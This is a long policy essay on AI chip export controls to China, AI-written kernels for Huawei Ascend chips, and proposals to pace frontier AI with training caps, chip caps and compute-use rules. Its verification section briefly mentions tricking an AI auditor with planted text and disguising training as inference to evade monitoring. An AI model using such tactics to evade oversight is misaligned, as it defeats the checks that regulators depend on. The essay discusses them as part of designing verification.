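Since the autumn of 2026, Chinese companies have been losing access to rented chips and distillation data at the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that their lag could grow to nine months. If it does, that will show that outside help mattered, but it will be hard to tell whether the chips or the data mattered more. It would be useful to compare companies that depended on both with those that have many Nvidia chips and rely little on distillation, such as ByteDance.

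## Whether automated research could speed up chipmaking in China

American controls can restrict the chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, because foreign firms design or make them. But the controls can't block chips that Chinese firms both design and make, so they will lose their effect if Chinese factories ever produce enough good chips. At the present pace, that is unlikely before the 2030s. Automated researchers could make it happen sooner, but they would speed up some parts of chipmaking far more than others.

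### How far behind Chinese chipmaking is

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. A roadmap analysis cited by Anthropic also puts the figure at 4% for 2026, and at 2% for 2027. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei at about 1–2% of American production. The institute's figure for the United States, 6.89 million B300s, is about the same as Epoch AI's for Nvidia when converted into H100s, so the two estimates differ mainly in their figures for Huawei.

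The gap between individual American and Chinese chips is growing too. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expected them to be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce it in quantity. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 750,000 use a slower kind. The other 510,000 use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls on it took effect or smuggled in afterwards. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

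SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has more spare capacity. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. But SMIC's production is slow and expensive. According to Asia Society, its most advanced process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and its yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. Tom's Hardware reported a JP Morgan estimate that turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology.

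### What the controls on chipmaking machines do

American rules restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips. Feith calls the machines possibly the most important export-control issue, because they determine how many chips China can make in the future. The clearest success is in EUV lithography, where the United States and the Netherlands have kept ASML's machines out of China since 2019.

Without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, SMIC prints its circuits with deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, so it needs several exposures of the same layer to make equally fine patterns. Each extra exposure adds time, cost and a risk of misalignment. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly this level until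 at least 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

Other export controls affect the stacking of chips. High-bandwidth memory connects its stacked chips through thousands of tiny vertical holes filled with copper. The controls cover the machines that fill these holes, but only some of the machines that etch them, because the etching controls apply to the American supplier Lam Research and not to Tokyo Electron in Japan. Most of the machines that align and bond one chip on top of another aren't covered.

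China also buys a lot of chipmaking equipment legally. Feith complains that American firms sell to China from offshore sites, and that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still provide machines, as well as the parts and repairs that factories need to keep their existing machines running. The MATCH Act aims to narrow these gaps.

### Three kinds of feedback

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI can write better software. It can improve chip technology, which covers the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. AI and robots can also produce more chips by building and running factories.

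Better software can reach every installed chip within days, but a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chip in quantity. Building a new factory takes even longer, because suppliers have to deliver the machines and engineers have to get them working together.

The table gives some typical times. The first comes from *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents improve software for Huawei's chips. The eight-month figure is JP Morgan's estimate, and the rest come from Epoch AI.

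| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| One AI agent tries to speed up one piece of chip software | 11 hours |
| SMIC turns a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip | 8 months |
| Huawei brings out its next generation of AI chip | 1 year |
| CXMT goes from 5,000 to 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory | 3 years |
| Huawei extends its method of stacking processors from phones to AI chips | 4 years |
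| China builds its own advanced lithography machines | Probably after 2030 |

Automated researchers could greatly shorten the first step, because most of its time goes to thinking. Thinking takes up much less of the later steps, which would still involve waiting for wafers, deliveries and construction.

### Software for the chips China already has

A chip gets close to its advertised speed only if it has an efficient program, called a kernel, for each operation in an AI model. Nvidia's CUDA platform has a large stock of good kernels. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind, according to Epoch AI. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper, argues that people can't write kernels by hand fast enough, because each new family of models brings new operations and number formats.

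AI models are much worse at writing code for Huawei's Ascend chips than for Nvidia's. *AgenticCANN* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a lack of examples, since the public code that models are trained on contains plenty of CUDA code for Nvidia chips and very little Ascend code. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models wrote working code on the first try in 44–53% of cases for CUDA and at most 2.1% for Ascend.

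This handicap seems to be temporary. Pan and colleagues, also at Huawei, gave AI agents a library of Ascend know-how and let them compile kernels, run them on a chip and correct the errors. Across 53 operations on the Ascend 950PR, the resulting kernels passed 98% of hidden test cases and ran 1.33 times as fast as the standard software on average. Researchers outside Huawei have had more mixed results. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, described in *Beyond Experience*, and tested it on the same 53 operations. Its kernels gave correct results in 69% of cases overall. For the hardest operations, which combine several steps in one program, the figure was only 35%, compared with less than 5% for two older methods.

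Kernels that engineers have already optimised are harder to improve. *AscendGYM* gave agents 17 working kernels from real AI workloads and measured how much faster they could make them. About 70% of the combinations of model and coding tool achieved a speedup of less than 1.2 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 achieved 1.69 times with one tool but only 1.05 times with another. One of the test kernels takes up only 8.8% of a small language model's computing time, so making it 1.69 times as fast would shorten the whole run by less than 4%.

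Some kernels have little room left for improvement. DeepSeek released programming tools for Ascend chips on 30 September 2026. Their matrix multiplication code reached 99.8% of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical speed under some conditions, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). In those conditions, no AI researcher could make it noticeably faster without a better chip. Other kernels are much further from their limits. Pan and colleagues' agents cut the running time of one complex operation by 47% over 20 rounds, but it still took about 13 times as long as the theoretical minimum. Some of the remaining gap can't be closed, because that minimum assumes ideal conditions.

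### DeepSeek's figures from live use

The best evidence on how much good software can help Chinese chips comes from DeepSeek's service. On 1 December 2026, the company published figures for its V4.1 Flash model running on the Ascend 950DT and on an unnamed rival chip. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that the industry believes the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
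|---|---|---|
| Median wait before the answer starts | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Speed of each answer, in tokens (pieces of words) per second | 138 | 239 |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

At equal prices, revenue measures how much work a chip does, so the rival did 2.7 times as much. If the rival was a B200, this is a good result for Huawei, because on paper a B200 has about 4.5 times the arithmetic power of a 950DT and twice the memory bandwidth. The figures suggest that Huawei's software no longer wastes much more of its chip's capacity than Nvidia's does, at least when very good engineers are running this model.

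However, the workload suited the Ascend chip, because about 97% of the input was already stored from earlier requests. This saved a lot of arithmetic, which is the chip's weak point. Automated researchers might well create similar conditions, since agents often reread the same long files. If so, Chinese chips would be better at running AI researchers than you would expect from their arithmetic speed.

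Training on Huawei's chips has been harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* reports that Huawei has since said its chips did part of the training for the lighter V4-Flash model, which DeepSeek released in preview in April 2026.

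Suppose AI-written software doubled the useful work of every Ascend chip. For a company that used only those chips, this would be like having twice as many, and at Greenblatt's exponent of 0.75 its automated research would go 1.7 times as fast. That is a large gain without a new factory, but such a doubling could happen only once or twice because each chip has a maximum speed. Even if Nvidia's customers gained nothing, Huawei's output would still be worth less than 8% of Nvidia's.

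### Designing better chips

Chip design is largely thinking and simulation, so AI should be able to help a good deal. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs, had found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's future AI chips. Chinese AI companies are also moving into chip design. DeepSeek is developing its own chip for running models, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*.

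A Chinese designer still has to work with SMIC's transistors. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's process to provide only about a 20% increase in density over that time. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger pieces of silicon or from more pieces in each package. Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is

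Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the piece. Epoch AI gives the example of a 1.37 cm² phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a D of 0.26. At that defect rate, 35% of pieces the size of those in the Ascend 950 (about 4 cm²) would work, but only 18% of those in the older 910C (about 6.65 cm²). This is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller in its newer chip, even though that left less room for circuits.

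Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another. China can still import most of the bonding machines it needs for this. Huawei says its first stacked phone chip, due in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area. Stacking is harder for AI chips, which are much larger and produce far more heat. A stack works only if every layer does, so with the defect rate above, about half of two-layer stacks the size of the phone chip would work, but fewer than 2% of 8 cm² stacks would. Huawei doesn't expect to use the method in an AI chip until 2030. AI could help engineers plan the wiring and cooling, but the engineers would still have to make and test the stacks to find out whether the designs worked.

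The time it takes to make a chip limits how quickly designers can learn from their mistakes. If AI reduced design time to zero, a company using SMIC could make a chip, test it and start on an improved version three times in two years. A TSMC customer could do this eight times, at three months a round. Both numbers may be higher in practice, because factories can rush small test batches and simulation can catch many errors early. But the company with the faster factory would still benefit more from instant design.

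### Raising yields and building machines

A chip factory puts each wafer through a long series of steps with many adjustable settings. AI could study the measurements, find the causes of defects and suggest better settings. Halving the defect rate in the example above would raise the yield of 4 cm² pieces from 35% to 59%, so the same wafers would provide 1.7 times as many working pieces. In 2026 this would hardly increase the number of AI chips, because Huawei is short of memory rather than processors. The same improvement at CXMT, which makes memory, would increase it much more.

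There is much less public evidence about what AI can do in factories than about what it can do in software. The main difficulty is that engineers don't learn whether a change has worked until the wafers come out. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished AI chip. Engineers can measure wafers along the way and try different settings on different wafers at once, but a factory that uses more wafers for experiments has fewer to sell. Trammell's point about research that must happen in sequence applies strongly here, because adding AI engineers wouldn't make a wafer finish sooner.

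EUV machines pose the same problem on a larger scale. China would need its own sources for parts that few firms can make. AI could help with the optics, the light source and the control software, but someone would still have to build each part and find out why it failed. If Chinese machines would otherwise be ready at the start of 2031, and AI halved the time remaining from the start of 2028, they would be ready in mid-2029. Factories would still have to install them and learn to use them.

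In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Chinese memory production expands 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. If AI brought this expansion forward by two years, Huawei would produce 12–18% as much computing power in 2028 as Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year, instead of 1%. This would seriously weaken the controls, although Huawei would still be far behind. Construction firms and equipment suppliers would also have to do four years' work in two.

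Chinese factories couldn't respond in time to affect a fast software explosion in 2027 or 2028, but over five or ten years China could replace much of its foreign chip supply.

### Who would have the better AI

American and allied firms would use AI for the same work, and they would probably have better models and more chips to run them on. Anthropic expects advanced AI to shorten semiconductor research and development, and it expects a lead in AI to widen leads in other technologies. Nvidia's customers can already benefit from AI-written kernels too. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote a kernel for Nvidia chips that ran 1.71 times as fast as a widely used existing one.

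Being behind has some advantages, though. Chinese engineers know that EUV lithography works and roughly how, so their AI would be solving problems that others have already solved. Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so it should have more easy improvements left to find. The same AI might therefore help Huawei more than Nvidia in percentage terms, at least at first.

American AI can also help Chinese chips directly. *AscendGYM*, a paper from a research institute in Shenzhen, names only two combinations that sped up every kernel, and they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A lead in AI gives American chipmakers an advantage only if their Chinese competitors can't use the same models.

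Better AI could also speed up chipmaking on the American side. If production grew by the same proportion on both sides, the ratio of chips would stay the same, which is enough if the controls are meant to preserve a lead. American gains would not help if the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, because every extra chip from a Chinese factory speeds up Chinese research regardless of what Nvidia makes.

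### Do the controls hasten self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, said in November 2026 that the halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments could speed up the switch to domestic chips. One also said that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

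The usual reply is that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls. Asia Society dates it to 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, and says that China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Feith points out that China also came to dominate or supply itself in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where it faced no comparable controls. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that the Chinese government knows the American government could cut off chips at any time, so temporarily relaxing the controls wouldn't change its plans. Chinese officials have told data centres to buy more than half of their chips, and factories half of their machines, from Chinese producers.

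This reply is convincing about the government but less so about private companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably have bought more Nvidia chips if they could, and would then have had less reason to spend engineers' time on Huawei's. Epoch AI thinks the shortage could start a cycle in which demanding customers find faults in CANN, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more customers. DeepSeek's tools are an early sign of this. The chip controls have therefore probably sped up the development of Chinese software and given Huawei more customers.

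The controls on chipmaking machines also encourage Chinese firms to develop replacements, but they directly limit how many chips those firms can make in the meantime. Lifting them would let SMIC and CXMT buy better equipment immediately, which would help Chinese chipmaking far more than losing that incentive would hurt it.

Automation weakens one of the main arguments for selling Nvidia's chips to China, that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. That dependence lasts because rewriting software for another chip takes scarce engineers a long time. DeepSeek's newly published code for running its model already supports both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. If AI agents can do most of the rewriting, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips while available and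 switch to Huawei's when necessary.

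## Using chip limits to slow the leading developers

Export controls may slow China, but they don't slow the leading American companies. Since the summer of 2026, many people at those companies have asked for a way to slow everyone down. Chips are an obvious place to start because, as Sastry and colleagues argued, officials can find them, count them and withhold them. But chip limits can take several forms, and automated research would weaken some much faster than others.

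### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). They worry that self-improving AI could outrun anyone's ability to control it, and they want the option to "buy time", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies (Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower improvement in AI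 capabilities now.

The letter doesn't specify what pacing would involve. Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, turn pacing into a conditional policy. The government would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. One of their example thresholds is an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move chips and staff out of the risky research. Companies could use those chips and staff to serve customers, build applications, or make further automation safer.

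Until then, nothing would change. Even afterwards, Fist and colleagues think AI might improve much faster than it does today. They mainly want to prevent daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They also ask how much time officials would have to make decisions if progress stayed exponential, a serious problem for any policy that waits for a warning sign.

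### Three kinds of limit

A training cap limits how many operations a developer may use to train one model. A chip cap limits how many chips a developer or a country may have. A use rule limits what companies do with their chips, such as how many they use for research, without limiting how many they have. Fist and colleagues propose a use rule that relies on incentives rather than a ban.

Training caps are the oldest of these ideas. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents an early draft treaty, co-written by Andrea Miotti, that would have banned AI systems above a set amount of compute worldwide. American bills have used similar thresholds for a milder purpose. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section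 Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). This threshold determines which developers the rules cover, but developers are allowed to exceed it.

### How a training cap erodes

Suppose a law banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, which 100,000 H100s could perform in about a month. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate that Ho and colleagues found, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in

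ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

A developer could then stay within the law and build a model that would have taken 10^27 operations when the law passed. If automated research made algorithms improve five times as fast, developers would reach that point in about 5 months.

After two years at the faster pace, efficiency would have risen about 59,000-fold. A model that once took the full 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^21, which a single H100 could perform in about seven weeks. To keep that capability out of reach, the government would have to lower the cap by the same factor and enforce it against anyone with even one such chip.

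The cap might work for longer than this if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many efficiency gains come from larger training runs, because developers would lose those gains under a fixed cap. At the 1.5-fold annual improvement found at small scale, the compute needed for a given capability would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold, or about 14 months if research went five times as fast. Fourteen months is still a short time for a law to remain effective, and the estimate covers only pre-training.

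A training cap also leaves most of a company's research unrestricted. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. A company that could no longer make those runs larger would probably use the spare chips to run more experiments and AI researchers, so it might find better algorithms slightly sooner.

A recent estimate suggests that delaying training achieves little. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The company did not stop its other research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities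 by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

### Why a chip cap lasts longer

A chip cap also becomes less effective over time, because better software gets more out of the same chips. But the cap limits how many automated researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can do, so it slows the research that improves the software.

The company whose automated research improves algorithms five times as fast as today would achieve the tenfold efficiency gain in about 5 months. If a cap cut it to a fifth of its chips, its research would slow by a factor of about 3.3 at Greenblatt's exponent of 0.75, and the same gain would take about 17 months. With a training cap alone, the gain would still take about 5 months, or slightly less.

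The government could greatly slow a leading developer's research without taking away any of its chips. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so after a one-year freeze on that growth, its automated research would be 2.8 times slower than without the freeze.

Even so, a constant cap would only delay a software intelligence explosion. A chip cap also doesn't control how a company uses its chips. A company with too few might turn customers away to protect its research, which is the opposite of what Fist and colleagues want. They make a similar complaint about the ban on new AI data centres proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The ban would slow AI research, but it would also prevent new computing power for other uses.

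### Rules on what chips are for

A rule limiting the share of compute a company uses for research can slow that research without reducing the compute available to customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If a rule limited that share to 20%, the company would have 3.3 times less compute for these purposes, and fully automated research would be about 2.4 times slower. Losing 70% of its chips across all uses would slow research by the same amount, but under the rule the company could more than double the compute it offers to customers.

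The AI Futures Project would go further. *How to pace the US frontier* gives four options, the simplest of which is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by making companies spend all their compute on inference. Lifland also favours capping the compute used for AI research, which combines a chip cap with a use rule. Unlike blocking models one at a time, such caps don't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a particular model is.

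Amodei prefers to limit the models that do the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up.

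These delays are short, but even the 14-day wait has several times the effect of the six-week training delay. This makes sense if most progress comes from research between the big training runs.

### Checking who complies

Ordinary law might be enough to enforce chip limits within one country. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action could enforce limits on American companies without any new technology. Amodei wants each company to host evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Such an evaluator could see from the company's own records which teams were using which chips.

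Rival governments would need stronger checks, since neither would rely on the other's word. What they would have to check depends on the limit.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to know | State of the tools in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip cap | How many chips each developer has, and where | Sales records, satellite images and some location software exist; a full registry is a proposal |
| Training cap | How many operations went into each model, even if several sites shared the work | Company records exist; outside checks are at an early stage |
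| Use rule | What the chips are doing, and for whom | Company records exist; outside checks are at an early stage and may never cover every rule |

Inspectors need the least access to enforce a chip cap, because they can count chips without seeing what runs on them. Even so, existing rules would give governments little help. American export rules require suppliers to report on some of the chips they send abroad, but most of the leading developers' chips are in the United States, where those rules don't apply. The location checks in the defence bill also apply only to exported chips.

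Inspectors could start checking how a data centre uses its chips by measuring its electricity use. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work in step and their power use peaks together. Power use is often lower and steadier when the chips run a model for customers, which is called inference. Early evidence suggests that training and inference may be easy to tell apart if the company isn't hiding anything. A company that wanted to cheat could make its training look like inference, though this might make the training less efficient.

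Automated research makes chip limits harder to enforce. An AI agent that writes code for an OpenAI research team uses a chip in much the same way as one that writes code for a paying customer. Inspectors using a power meter might therefore detect a large training run but miss thousands of AI researchers. To enforce a rule against using inference for research, they would need to know who had asked for the work and why.

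Fist and colleagues describe three methods that look more closely at the work itself:

- Chips could report on the programs they run. Nvidia's current chips can already do this in a limited way, but they would need much better protection against tampering.
- Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work and compare the results, much as a tax office audits a few returns.
- A trusted AI system could read the confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The company might try to trick it with text planted in the records.

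None of these is ready. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verification. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry to build a pilot data centre, and contests in which teams win prizes for breaking a mock agreement without getting caught. They concede that some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows reinforcement learning only when it makes a model safer.

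All of this assumes that inspectors know where the data centres are. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden ones by studying satellite and infrared images and by tracing chips through the supply chain. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger suggests that a very large data centre is hard to hide, but smaller ones are easier. The roughly 50,000 processors that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed's sites would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. If their owner divided them as Greenblatt and Lifland's imagined company does, a fifth of them could run about 2,200 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person, and the rest could be used for experiments and training. The owner also wouldn't need to hide a staff of human researchers.

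### A draft treaty and a draft law

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations in a training run and enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and checking their use. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

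The research ban is needed because the training cap would erode without it, as in the example above. The ban would be the hardest part to enforce while people do the research, because a person can think about algorithms without a data centre. Automated researchers need one, so the inspections that protect the cap could also find some of the banned research. But the drafters believe their proposal would be technically sufficient only if governments adopted it now, and that advances in AI would weaken it. If a good AI researcher could one day run on a handful of chips, a chip registry would not detect it.

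American legislation is less ambitious but further along. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to their models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the centre could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

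Chips are an input, so the wording seems broad enough to cover a training cap, a chip cap or a use rule. The big advantage of limiting capabilities instead is that the limit wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved, since it would apply to what a model can do, however few chips the developer used. But someone would have to measure capabilities reliably, including those of models that a company never releases.

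The bill's main weakness is that most of its powers would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost at once. If automation made algorithms improve five times as fast over that period, the companies would make as much algorithmic progress before the first limit applied as they would in seven and a half years at the recent rate.

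The bill may not pass anyway. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that it has one Republican sponsor and that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The accord he signed in September with the heads of the leading companies relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as safety audits.

### Lost benefits

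Slowing AI development could delay cures and reduce economic growth. Supporters of a slowdown reply that nobody would lose the AI they already have. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's chatbots, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit them. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* agrees that existing AI could drive years of growth, but adds that this would require more data centres.

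That reply therefore works much better for a use rule than for a chip cap, which would limit the spread of existing AI as well as research on new AI. It also doesn't apply to patients whose disease only a more capable model could cure. How much that matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how likely a disaster would be without it, and supporters and critics disagree about both.

### Rivals and cheats

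If only honest developers follow a limit, the others gain an advantage. Within the United States, a law covering every company could solve this. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, said no developer was willing to stop alone, and under a common rule none would have to.

Competition with China makes it harder to slow the leading developers. Amodei thinks that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them, so he wants to combine limits at home with tighter export controls. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, predicting that limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese companies stay close partly by copying American work, and they would have less new work to copy if American companies slowed down.

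Chip counts give some support to both sides. If America has ten times China's usable compute and limits its companies to a fifth of their compute, it will still have twice as much as China. Its fully automated research would go 1.7 times as fast as China's, compared with 5.6 times before the cut. But if China pooled most of its chips in one project, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading American project would start with only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese one. After the same cut, it would have 0.3 to 0.4 times as many, and the Chinese project would be faster.

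Lifland doubts that America's lead could ever provide enough time to make superintelligence safe, because that might take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

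American officials may also never consider their lead large enough to slow down safely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead America needed to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. If no lead would be enough, tighter export controls might give America room to slow down without it ever doing so.

### Concentrated power

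Whoever decides which developers get chips, or what they may do with them, has a lot of power over the industry. A government could abuse that power, and large companies could lobby for rules that keep smaller rivals out. Fist and colleagues make this risk one of their tests for any policy. A rule that held each company to its present number of chips would lock in the current ranking, whereas a single ceiling for all companies would restrict only the largest.

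Doing nothing could also concentrate power. Fist and colleagues warn that a company with automated research might use models far better than any it sells, and gain a large economic or even political advantage over everyone else. Amodei agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't block them secretly or on a whim. Inspectors would have less power to abuse under a cap on chips than under a rule about how chips are used, because they wouldn't need to see what anyone was computing.

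### A jump when the limits lift

Progress delayed by a temporary limit can arrive all at once when the limit ends. Suppose a training cap holds runs at their present size for two years while companies' chip stocks grow 3.3-fold a year. When the cap ends, companies could train models with 11 times as much compute. If the government had instead paused all new models but allowed research on algorithms to continue, companies could also use two years of better algorithms, and effective training compute would jump about 100-fold in total. A chip cap would lead to a smaller jump because companies would not have acquired the extra chips, though they might buy many once it ended.

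felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and that one which ends before the most dangerous period may leave people with no more time when it comes, or even less. The essay suggests caps that rise at a rate officials can adjust. If the training cap in the example doubled every year, companies could increase their training runs only 2.7-fold when it ended, instead of 11-fold.
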